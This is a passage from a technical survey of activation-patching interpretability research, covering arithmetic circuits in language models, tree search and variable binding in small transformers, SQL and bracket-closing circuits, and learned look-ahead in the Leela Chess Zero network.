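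These results show that the labels predict which sums a neuron matters for, but they explain the model's mistakes less well. On average, Llama3-8B had more applicable neurons for the prompts it got wrong than for those it got right, and in the wrong cases these neurons promoted the right answer only slightly less. All four models treat numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues note that models that split numbers into digits may work differently.

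### Helices and heuristics

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a method closer to the Clock algorithm. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. In their account, these models represent a number as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. Position on the line increases with the number, and numbers with the same last digit, such as 7, 17 and 27, share a point on the circle of period 10.

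They tested this with a variant of denoising. While GPT-J processed a sum with a different first number, they patched in the fitted helix's approximation of the original number's activation. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for a standard compression of the activation to the same number of dimensions. The helix therefore contains most of what GPT-J needs for addition. The helix did worse than the compression on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving equations like x − a = 0, so the model probably uses other information for those tasks.

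Further patching suggested how GPT-J combines the helices. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the prompts. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these neurons with formulas built from the same line and periods, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance. But they could not isolate the core step of the Clock algorithm, which turns the two helices into one. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods these models use.

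The two accounts largely describe different levels, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. The helix describes how a whole activation represents a number, while the heuristics describe how single neurons respond to it. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 repeats every 10 numbers, so one paper would describe it as a digit rule and the other as a wave with period 10. Even numbers correspond to period 2, and the helix's line and its circle of period 100 can pick out ranges. Both papers also describe many weak signals that add up most strongly at the right answer.

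Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons together carry out one general procedure. An exact Clock would work equally well for every sum, but Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that stay inactive on some prompts that fit their rule. This counts against an exact algorithm but not against an approximate one. The studies are also hard to compare directly because one covers four operations on numbers up to 300 and the other mainly covers addition up to 99.

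Later work on Llama models also suggests periodic structure. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) describes digit directions that are related by rotations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) took activations from layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B while it processed the question "What is six months after August?", and patched part of them into an ordinary sum. The model answered 14, apparently because August is the eighth month and 6 + 8 = 14. The patch also made 114 more likely. A helix could produce this kind of error, because 14 and 114 share a point on all four of its circles and differ only along the line.

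### Longer numbers

Gemma-2-2B splits numbers into digits, so it has to combine several tokens to read a multi-digit number. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, asked whether it adds long numbers the same way as short ones. They patched its attention heads separately for all 64 combinations of lengths from one to eight digits, using 1,000 pairs of prompts for each. The important heads fell into three broad groups, depending on whether the numbers had equal lengths, one of them had a single digit, or neither.

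Sun and colleagues interpret these differences as changes of algorithm, but their evidence is preliminary. They patched only attention heads, assuming that MLPs mainly retrieve facts, but in the studies of single-token numbers, MLPs did most of the calculation. The different heads could be collecting digits from different positions for the same calculation.

In the 2025 follow-up, Sun ranked over 79,000 edges of the same model by importance for each combination of lengths. Accuracy tended to change where the rankings changed. This suggests that unstable circuits are linked to errors, but the correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other.

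Researchers have had little success in isolating a carry step in longer sums. Mueller and colleagues found at most faint signs of one in two models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) patched activations between matched problems with opposite carries. It subtracted the effect of a patch from the same problem to allow for disruption caused by patching itself. The effect on the target digit failed the checks that the researchers had set in advance. That final test used only 15 pairs of problems, so it is weak evidence that no carry exists, but none of these studies shows that the models carry as people do on paper.

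### Computing a sum without checking it

A model can calculate a sum correctly and still classify a wrong answer to it as valid. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf et al., 2025) studies this in Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3-Mini and two 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5. The models had to classify short solutions to word problems as valid or invalid. One solution might end "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", while its counterfactual had 13 in both places. Using edge attribution patching, the researchers found almost perfectly faithful circuits of 100 to 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total.

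Many of the important edges led to attention heads in the middle layers that check whether the two stated numbers match. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads. If the models rely on these heads, they should miss an error that appears twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", and they usually did. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12% of these prompt pairs correctly, compared with about 60% when the error appeared once. Patching six consistency heads from a prompt with a single error made the model detect many of the repeated errors.

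All four models could nevertheless predict the right sum every time. Probes recovered that sum only from the higher layers, after the consistency heads had compared the stated numbers. To test whether the sum becomes available too late, the researchers took the residual stream from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B and added it to layer 1 at the next digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on single errors.

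This is a strong result for such a simple intervention, and it shows that the model can use the later information to detect errors. It doesn't rule out other reasons why the model normally misses them. The tests covered only sums of two single-digit numbers in four small models. Larger models may check arithmetic differently, and a model that writes out the calculation again can use its own result as new input.

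### Digits, words and code

The circuits described so far were found using sums written in fixed formats. In July 2026, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested whether three Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters use the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. The researchers used attribution patching to select 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then ran exact activation patching on each one. The overlap between the three formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. In Llama-3-8B, keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved most of the performance on addition and subtraction, while removing them made performance collapse quickly.

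They also looked for problems that a model solved in one format but not another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Patching random neurons corrected almost none. The paper concludes that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from that circuit's activations.

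The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the successful run had already computed the answer to the same sum and the patch may have just copied it. The result is good evidence that the formats share the neurons that write the answer, but the model could still calculate the answer differently across formats. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same kinds of heuristic in all three formats, although partial agreement was much higher.

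In September 2026, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues reported much less overlap between the circuits for digits and number words (*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*). They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using attribution patching between problems with opposite signs, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. For each format, they took the top 1% of MLP neurons as the circuit. The last column of the table divides the number of neurons shared by both circuits by the number in either.

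| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit also belong to the other. This is far more than the roughly 0.005 expected by chance, but the circuits still differ enough that it's hard to describe them as one circuit for all formats.

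The two studies may disagree partly because they chose different prompts. The July study identified its neurons using only sums the model got right, while the September study also included the many sums models got wrong. Within a format, de Varda and colleagues found that models usually relied more on the digit circuit's neurons when they answered correctly. Models that hardly used those neurons almost always failed, but using them did not guarantee success. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about the next token predicted correct answers better than circuit use did, slightly in English and clearly in Spanish and Italian.

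## Tree search, variable lookup and formal languages

Searching a tree or tracing a variable through a program takes a series of steps, each depending on the one before, whereas a sum has only a few parts and a language model can produce its answer at a single position. Patching can test where in the network each step takes place. Researchers have tried this in small transformers trained for one such task and in general language models, with quite different results.

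### Climbing a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies the pathfinding model introduced earlier, which has six layers with one attention head each. The model reads the edges of a 16-node tree, then the goal and the root, and outputs the path one node at a time. To choose between the root's two children, it has to work out in a single forward pass which one leads to the goal.

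Suppose the edges are 4→6, 2→4, 2→5, 1→2 and 1→3, the root is 1 and the goal is 6, so the right path is 1, 2, 4, 6. The first layer's head copies the first node of each edge to the position of the second, so the position of 6 holds the whole edge 4→6. Linear probes support this, as their F1 score for recovering an edge from its second node rose from 0.11 before the layer to 1.00 (perfect) after it. The same head copies the goal to the last position.

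The later layers then climb the tree from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues call their heads deduction heads. They work like induction heads in reverse, copying what came before the matching token instead of what came after it. In the example, the last position changes as follows:

| Layer | What the head does at the last position | Path held there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the goal | 6 |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends at 6 | 4→6 |
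| 3 | Finds the edge that ends at 4 | 2→4→6 |
| 4 | Finds the edge that ends at 2 | 1→2→4→6 |

The path has now reached the root, so the model outputs 2, the next node along it. It then repeats the process from the new last position. With one layer for merging edges and five for climbing, the model can trace a path of up to five edges this way.

### Swaps that should change nothing

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations can be exchanged without affecting behaviour. The method keeps the proposed variable the same, lets everything else vary, and checks whether the model still performs well, whereas most patching experiments change a variable and look for a change in the output.

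According to the hypothesis, the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal, which is 2 in the example. Now take a different tree, in which the path to the goal ends 2→7→3. The node two edges above the goal is again 2, so the head's output from this tree should work just as well in the first one. The researchers made many such swaps and calculated how much of the model's performance survived:

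recovery = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L_model is the normal model's loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. This model's vocabulary has 35 tokens, so L_random is ln 35, or 3.56. If the normal loss were 0.06 and the swaps raised it to 0.41 (invented figures), the recovery would be 90%.

For paths of up to L − 1 edges, where L is the number of layers, recovery was close to 100%. Recovery needs to be that high to count as good evidence because, with the invented normal loss, a model that guessed between the root's two children would have a loss of 0.69 and still score 82%.

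The same problem arose in an early use of the method, on a tiny transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The main claims about this model recovered 88% to 93% of the loss. A more detailed explanation recovered 72%, but its loss was 1.22. That is higher than the loss of about 0.57 from always predicting a 26% chance that a string is balanced, which was the share of balanced strings in the data.

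A head with no effect on the output would also pass a scrubbing test, so the method needs support from other evidence. For the first two layers, Brinkmann and colleagues found the expected behaviour directly in the weight matrices. The MLPs make that analysis intractable in later layers, where the evidence is mainly the scrubbing results and attention patterns.

### Longer paths

When the goal is more than five edges away, the model also uses positions that no longer hold anything useful, such as commas, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. Each one starts from some other node and climbs the tree in parallel with the last position. Suppose the last position holds 8→9→7, where 7 is the goal, and a register token holds 3→5→8. Both paths contain 8, so the model can join them into 3→5→8→9→7.

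The register tokens come before the goal in the input, so the model can't use the goal to choose which paths to compute at them. Their starting nodes depend mostly on position. For example, position 36 usually starts from node 6, unless 6 is a leaf or appears later in the list.

To test whether the model uses these extra paths, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the register tokens after layer 4 with its values from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and very little at five, but it clearly lowered the logit difference at greater distances. These results fit the proposed division of labour well, although the predictions did not depend entirely on the register tokens.

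A simpler rule of thumb also contributes. The heads in the last two layers attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its second node and raises the logit of its first, and nodes already on the path lower their own logits. If every effect has size 1, the totals for the first step in the example are:

| Node | Raised by | Lowered by | Total |
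|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Being on the path | −1 |
| 2 | 2→4, 2→5 | – | +2 |
| 3 | – | – | 0 |
| 4 | 4→6 | 2→4 | 0 |
| 5 | – | 2→5 | −1 |
| 6 | – | 4→6 | −1 |

The rule favours children of the current node that have children of their own. It picks 2 regardless of where the goal is, and would help little if 3 also had children. It works fairly well on long paths because a 16-node tree with a long path has few side branches.

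Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing but left the last two layers' inputs from register tokens and edges intact, and they recovered most of the performance at all path lengths. This is weaker evidence than the result for short paths because it leaves part of the network untested. They also analysed only one trained model, and only on edge lists that run from the leaves up to the root, although the model was trained on edges in random order.

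Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict a model's mistakes. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, trained small transformers on tasks that included adding 1 to a binary number. They altered tokens and position encodings while the model wrote its answer, rather than patching activations. They concluded that one model copies the digits that stay the same, then writes a 1 followed by zeros. For 1011, it would copy the first 1 and then write 100, which gives 1100. From flaws in the reconstructed algorithm, they correctly predicted 91% of the failures on this task. The pathfinding model is harder to test this way because it makes so few mistakes.

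### Following a number through a program

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a model with 12 layers of eight heads to look up variables. Each program has 16 assignments and a final line that asks for one variable's value. Here is a shorter example:

```
k = 3
r = k
m = 7
p = m
t = p
#t:
```

The answer is 7, which the model can find by going from t to p to m. This takes three steps, or hops, and the training programs needed between one and four. The other assignments are distractors. In early experiments with simpler programs, models could find the answer with shortcuts such as choosing the longest chain, so Wu and colleagues added long distractor chains. The final model solved over 99.9% of the test programs.

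The counterfactual changes only the number at the end of the chain, for example from 7 to 4. A patch succeeds if it makes the new number the model's top choice. The relevant lines move from program to program, so the researchers chose positions by their role in the chain, which let them average over programs with quite different layouts. In the example, these positions are the 7, the m in "p = m", the p in "t = p", the t in the last line and the colon after it.

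In most programs where the answer wasn't on the first line, the number moved along the chain from one line to the next. Patching single heads showed which ones carried it (6.5 means head 5 in layer 6):

| Step | Main heads |
|---|---|
| First hop | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
| Second and third hops | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| To the output position | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 helps with both the second and third hops, which suggests that the number has a similar form at each stage. But in programs with four hops, the researchers could not trace the number after the first hop.

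Wu and colleagues also swapped only part of the residual stream. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the number or the variable name on a line, and used them to pick out 10 directions for numbers and 26 for names. Swapping these directions produced the predicted answer 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names. Unlike DAS, the classifiers were not trained on the effects of swaps, so this result is less likely to be an interpretability illusion.

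Probes were much less successful. At the ends of lines, the best ones identified only 31% of assigned variables' values, and got every value right only 9% of the time. The model therefore doesn't seem to keep a full table of variables there, at least in a form a linear probe can read.

### A shortcut that survived training

The model learned the task in three phases, and five more training runs with different random seeds were similar. In the first 800 steps, it learned only that the answer is a number, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often gives the right answer because long chains tend to start early in the program. After about step 14,000, the model began to learn the general method, and accuracy eventually passed 99%.

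The first-line shortcut remained in the finished model, while the second-line shortcut faded. In programs with two or more hops and the answer on the first line, the model's first layers move the number directly to the final colon instead of passing it along the chain. Throughout the rest of training, patching the colon at layer 2 changed the answer in over 80% of programs with a first-line answer.

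Tests on programs of other lengths support this finding. When the answer was on the second line or later, the model did well on programs of 2 to 25 lines. When it was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. Patching had shown that the model uses a separate route when the answer is on the first line, and that route seems to work only near the training length.

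The model also handled programs with up to 13 hops when the answer wasn't on the first two lines. This is hard to reconcile with a mechanism that moves the number one hop at a time through layers 6 to 9. The model may sometimes cover several hops at once, or these programs may be easier than their length suggests. If the programs still had 16 assignments, a chain of 13 would leave room for only three distractors, so there would be few wrong numbers to choose from.

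### Database queries

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is closer to practical programming. In Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), in *TinySQL*, the model receives a request in English and a schema, which lists the columns of a table, and has to write the query. The five levels of the dataset are:

| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CS1 | Selecting columns from a table | `SELECT price FROM products` |
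| CS2 | Sorting | `ORDER BY price DESC` |
| CS3 | Counts, averages and other summaries | `AVG(price)` |
| CS4 | Filters | `WHERE price > 20` |
| CS5 | A second table | `JOIN orders` |

The researchers further trained three existing language models on this data. The smallest, TinyStories, has two layers with 16 attention heads each and had been trained on simple stories. The other two were Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion.

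Each counterfactual replaced one item, such as the table name in the schema but not in the request, with a random word. On the basic version of CS1, this showed that TinyStories took table names from the schema and column names from the request, which it could do because both used the same names. Harrasse and colleagues therefore also made versions where the request often uses synonyms, such as "earnings" for a column called "salary". The circuits below come from models trained on these versions.

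They searched for circuits with edge attribution patching, using 15 batches of 100 pairs for each item. From each batch they took the top ten edges, then kept only those that appeared in every batch, or in at least 80% of batches for CS3. Finally, they ablated every attention head that had no connection to these edges. The results for TinyStories were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Heads kept, out of 32 | Accuracy recovered |
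|---|---|---|---|
| CS1 | CS1 | 14 | 85.4% |
| CS3 | CS1 | 19 | 97.6% |
| CS3 | CS2 | 16 | 74.6% |
| CS3 | CS3 | 18 | 78.3% |

These circuits narrow the search only modestly, since each keeps around half the heads and all the MLPs. The results for the larger models were even less precise. Their top edges often involved MLPs, and keeping only the few selected heads recovered 5% to 10% of accuracy. Keeping every layer that contained a selected head recovered 71.6% in Qwen, but that meant keeping 14 of its 24 layers. In Llama, the same rule kept 14 of 16 layers.

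Harrasse and colleagues also selected components with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Qwen, this method recovered 88.1% and could pick out single heads, but it kept about 70% of the model's components.

Circuits could be much smaller with mean ablation than with zero ablation. One kept a single head in TinyStories and apparently recovered 99% of accuracy. However, random circuits of the same size did about as well, so such scores don't show which heads matter. Despite the drawbacks described earlier, the researchers preferred zero ablation, which gave larger circuits that did clearly better than random ones.

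Patching results also varied considerably between similar prompts, even when every prompt asked for the first column of a three-column table. An average over such prompts may not describe the mechanism for any one of them.

### Brackets that the model fails to close

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied a mistake that general language models make in simple code. Given the following prompt, a model should close all three brackets:

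```
#print the string 372
print(str(str(372
```

The seven models tested have 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and each has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets. All were almost perfect when the prompt needed one or two. GPT-2 XL never got three or four right, while Llama2-7B always got three right but got four right only 1% of the time.

In the main analysis, the researchers multiplied each component's output by the matrix that produces the logits, rather than using patching. They then checked which of the four tokens got the highest logit. Many components were right for only one number of brackets. A few were more reliable, and head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7B was right almost every time for all four numbers, better than the full model's average of 96%.

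Single neurons are more limited because each one writes along a fixed direction. A positive activation promotes some tokens and suppresses others, and a negative activation does the reverse. One neuron in CodeLlama promotes a single bracket in some prompts and four in others, depending on the sign of its activation, but it also promotes three brackets when it promotes four. Many components similarly promote wrong answers along with the right one.

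Rai and colleagues argue that the models contain sound mechanisms but that faulty ones often outweigh them. To test this, they multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. Accuracy on one and two brackets didn't drop, so the change didn't simply make the model favor longer answers. This is convincing evidence that GPT-2 XL already had the information it needed, although the test covered only one prompt template.

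Patching gave a less tidy picture. The researchers changed one opening bracket in the prompt to two and followed the procedure that Nikankin and colleagues had used for arithmetic. They first tried gradient-based estimates, but these did not produce reasonably faithful circuits, so they patched heads exactly and left all the MLPs in place. The table shows how many heads a circuit needed for a faithfulness of at least 0.9, counting a head separately at each position:

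| Model | One bracket | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 1 | 1,264 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | 8,179 | – | – |
| Llama2-7B | 9 | 24 | 50 | – |
| CodeLlama-7B | 31 | 23 | 5 | 152 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6 | 5 | 146 | 157 |

The dashes mark cases where the model got few or no answers right. GPT-2 XL got every answer right on two brackets, but its circuit includes an average of nearly seven positions for each of the model's 1,200 heads. One head is enough for GPT-2 small only because the circuit also includes every MLP.

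Strengthening heads that matter in a patching experiment doesn't always improve accuracy. Strengthening the heads that patching ranked highest helped the larger models but mostly failed in the smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten reliable heads raised accuracy on four brackets to about 100%, but also strengthening five heads that patching had identified at earlier positions reduced it to 4%. Those five heads probably supply information to later components, which can make errors when the signal is too strong.

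The models can also solve the task in more than one way. In Pythia-6.9B, two non-overlapping sets of four heads could each bring accuracy on four brackets to about 100%.

### Code with misleading names

The names and comments in a program can contradict its instructions. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In the first, the name or comment matches the code. For example, a function described as testing for even numbers might return `n % 2 == 0`. The second version changes "even" to "odd" in the description, and the third changes the 0 to 1 in the code. Each replacement has the same number of tokens as the original, so the later positions still line up.

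Four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to predict what each function returns. A misleading name or comment lowered accuracy by an average of 39.7 percentage points, and many of the wrong answers matched what the name or comment suggested. These figures probably overstate how often ordinary code misleads the models, because the researchers kept only examples that had fooled at least one of them.

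They then patched the residual stream at every layer and position from the first change onwards, in both directions between the matching and conflicting versions. The strongest effects appeared at three places:

| Position | Typical layer of strongest effect | Median normalised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words | 2 | 1.01 |
| Certain tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| Last position | 23–26 | 1.00 |

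The high scores in the first and last rows are unsurprising, because those patches almost replace the input or the output. The middle row is more informative, because half of the experiments had at most one such intermediate token, which suggests that the information passes through only a few places. In the even and odd numbers example, one of these tokens was the 0 in the code. The median of 0.52 is somewhat inflated because the researchers took the best layer for each token and ignored scores below 0.3.

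The pattern was similar when the models wrote tests for the functions, though information about the conflict also passed through tokens in the test before the models wrote the expected result. Abdelsalam and colleagues did not patch individual heads or MLPs, so their results show where to look for a circuit but don't identify one.

### Why the specialised models were easier to explain

Patching supported a step-by-step account of both models trained from scratch for a single task. For tree search, Brinkmann and colleagues identified which node each layer adds and confirmed it by swapping activations. For variable lookup, Wu and colleagues traced one number from line to line, except on the longest chains. In general language models, patching mostly showed which positions or heads mattered, and reproducing the behaviour could require thousands of them.

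Some of this difference comes from what the researchers set out to do. Rai and colleagues chose to study components that affect the output directly rather than reconstruct a whole circuit, and Abdelsalam and colleagues wanted to locate information. Neither study ruled out a simple algorithm. The structure of the specialised models also made them easier to analyse. The pathfinding model has only six heads, so finding the important head in a layer is trivial.

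Model size is only part of the explanation. TinyStories has two layers, yet its SQL circuits included about half its heads, and its patching results changed from prompt to prompt. It had learned English before SQL and had to relate words in a request to names in a schema. The docstring circuit shows that clearer results are possible in a model trained on ordinary text, although that model was also small and its task was simpler.

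A fairer comparison would use the same task and the same test in both kinds of model. For example, researchers could give a general language model lists of edges and check whether swaps between trees preserve its answers. Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether large language models solve the problem in a similar way.

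## Chess

Chess lies between the tasks of small specialised models and those of general language models. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, learned only one task, but nobody knows a short algorithm for playing chess well, so researchers have no exact causal model to compare the network with. Chess engines can work out the best line of play in many positions, however, so researchers can still ask the narrower question of whether the network looks ahead, using a later move to choose the present one, or only recognises promising patterns on the board.

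### A transformer with 64 positions

Leela normally combines a network with a search program that tries out many continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network without the search. This network takes a single board position and assigns a probability to every legal move. A bot using a slightly smaller version reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far beyond most amateurs. The network has 15 layers of 24 attention heads and 109 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small.

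Each of the 64 squares is a position in the transformer, and its embedding records which piece stands there. Attention runs in both directions, so every square can receive information from every other square in every layer.

A language model produces its answer at the last position, but Leela computes the logit of a move from two squares. After the last layer, small MLPs turn the final vector at each square into a source vector, s, and a target vector, t. For a rook moving from d4 to h4,

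logit(d4→h4) = s_d4 · t_h4

The network does this for all 64 × 64 pairs of squares, rules out illegal moves and applies softmax. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

Leela's attention has an unusual extra term, which depends on the whole board. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this kind of term with a rook on c1. The ordinary query and key scores favour important pieces, the extra term favours squares a rook's move away, and together they direct the rook's attention to an enemy knight on c5. The extra term makes it harder to explain why a head attends where it does, so Jenner and colleagues took the attention weights as given. They also trained the network further to work without the seven previous positions of the game, because every counterfactual board would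 otherwise have needed a made-up history.

### Puzzles and boards chosen with a weaker network

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning first move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. A "move" here means one player's turn, so the third move is the first player's second.

The puzzles had to be hard to judge at a glance, so a tiny convolutional network with 390,000 parameters served as a filter. A puzzle was dropped if this network gave any of the player's moves in the line a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which made the line predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

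For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred counterfactual boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept legal boards on which Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%, while the small network's log-odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. It also discarded boards that greatly improved the player's position, since these often just made a better move available. Of the remaining boards, it chose the one that changed the small network's output least. Comparing the networks helps exclude obvious changes, such as a pawn that attacks the target square, because these should affect both networks, while a change that matters only later in the line should mainly affect Leela.

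This procedure favours puzzles that call for look-ahead, so the results can't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary games. The filter also favours sacrifices, in which the player gives up a piece for a later gain. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent answers the first move by capturing the piece that made it, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The small network may also miss a change for other reasons, such as failing to recognise a complicated pattern.

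The way the positions were selected also partly determines the size of the patching effects. A fall from at least 50% to below 10% lowers the log-odds by at least 2.2, so there is always a large change for patching to locate. Selection is less of a concern for the more interesting question of where in the network that change appears, because the filters don't refer to the third move's target square and the researchers did not tune them on interpretability results. Still, a small change that ruins a combination may often do so by affecting what a piece could do from that square.

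The evidence bears on three separate claims: that Leela represents future moves, that it uses these representations, and that they determine its output. A probe's results can be evidence of representation, but showing use requires an intervention. Even then, information may affect the output without determining it, because other parts of the network can outweigh it.

### Reading future moves from activations

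Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the third move's target square. The probe compares the activation at the first move's target square with the activation at every other square, much as an attention head compares a query with keys. Its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so most of the information must come from what Leela learned. This is good evidence that Leela represents the third move's target square in puzzles that it solves and that have a predictable line.

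Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to lines of five and seven moves. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh move they did only slightly better than on a random network. They also found the squares of the opponent's replies with high accuracy. But patching those squares had little effect when they differed from the player's target squares, so there is much less evidence that Leela uses this information directly.

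### Following a puzzle through the layers

In one of the puzzles from 2024, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The counterfactual board differs only on h6. A rook on h4 attacks along the h-file, so this change can affect whether it gives mate.

Jenner and colleagues used noising, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much the log-odds of the knight move fell. The largest effect was at h6 in an early layer, h4 in a middle layer, and g6 in a late layer. The effects at h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the boards differ only at h6 and the knight's logit depends directly on g6. But h4 is neither the changed square nor the knight's destination, so its importance suggests that the network uses information about the rook's later move.

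The same pattern held on average. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For a demanding comparison, the researchers took the largest effect on each board among the roughly 61 squares other than the changed one and the two target squares. These maxima averaged only 0.55.

They then patched the heads one by one, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. It often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's, from h4 to g6 in the example. In 29.8% of puzzles, the weight on this connection was the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, yet setting this one to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together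 had a much smaller effect.

Other heads attend along the paths of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, and tested whether these heads help compute the consequences of the third move. For example, if that move was a rook move to h4, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to the rook's starting square. In 60% of the puzzles with longer lines, this kind of ablation lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5. Ablating the heads for other pieces, or using a random square instead, had little effect.

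### Different routes for different lines

These effects are generally weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In these puzzles, removing the single connection in L12H12 does less damage than removing all the others.

Cruz sorted puzzles by which target squares coincide. In three-move puzzles, L12H12 was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially if the line ended in checkmate. When all three target squares were different, no single head stood out. In longer lines, L12H12 sometimes carried information from the fifth move's target square to the first move's. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, mattered more in lines without checkmate. Leela therefore seems to move this information by several routes.

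Cruz also tested whether Leela compares alternatives, using about 600 puzzles in which it had two leading candidates for the first move. Patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other, as we would expect if the two lines compete. However, the effects were small, and the four groups shown contained only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

These tests show that information on the squares of future moves affects the choice of the current move, but none shows that Leela plays through the moves in order. It could have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a rook can reach h4, and recognise this as one pattern. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

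### Solutions that the last layers override

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at puzzles that the same network gets wrong. Their version of the logit lens, a method that converts intermediate activations into an output, sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and uses the policy head to select a move.

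The choice can change several times. In one solved puzzle, Black sacrifices a knight on g3 and then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h6. The table shows the probability of three possible first moves, counting layers from 0:

| After layer | Knight to g3 (right) | Queen to g1 | Rook to h6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27% | 23% | 3% |
| 9 | 19% | 49% | 9% |
| 11 | 39% | 22% | 28% |
| 12 | 28% | 3% | 52% |
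| 13 | 49% | 2% | 10% |
| 14 (output) | 88% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The queen move is a check that loses the queen. The rook move, which briefly ranks first after layer 12, is the mating move played one turn too early.

In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranks first after an earlier layer but not in the output. In one, a rook sacrifice on g4 had a probability of 88% after layer 10 and 61% after layer 13, but only 12% in the output, where a safer rook move had 40%. Using filters similar to those from 2024, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela chose a quiet move instead.

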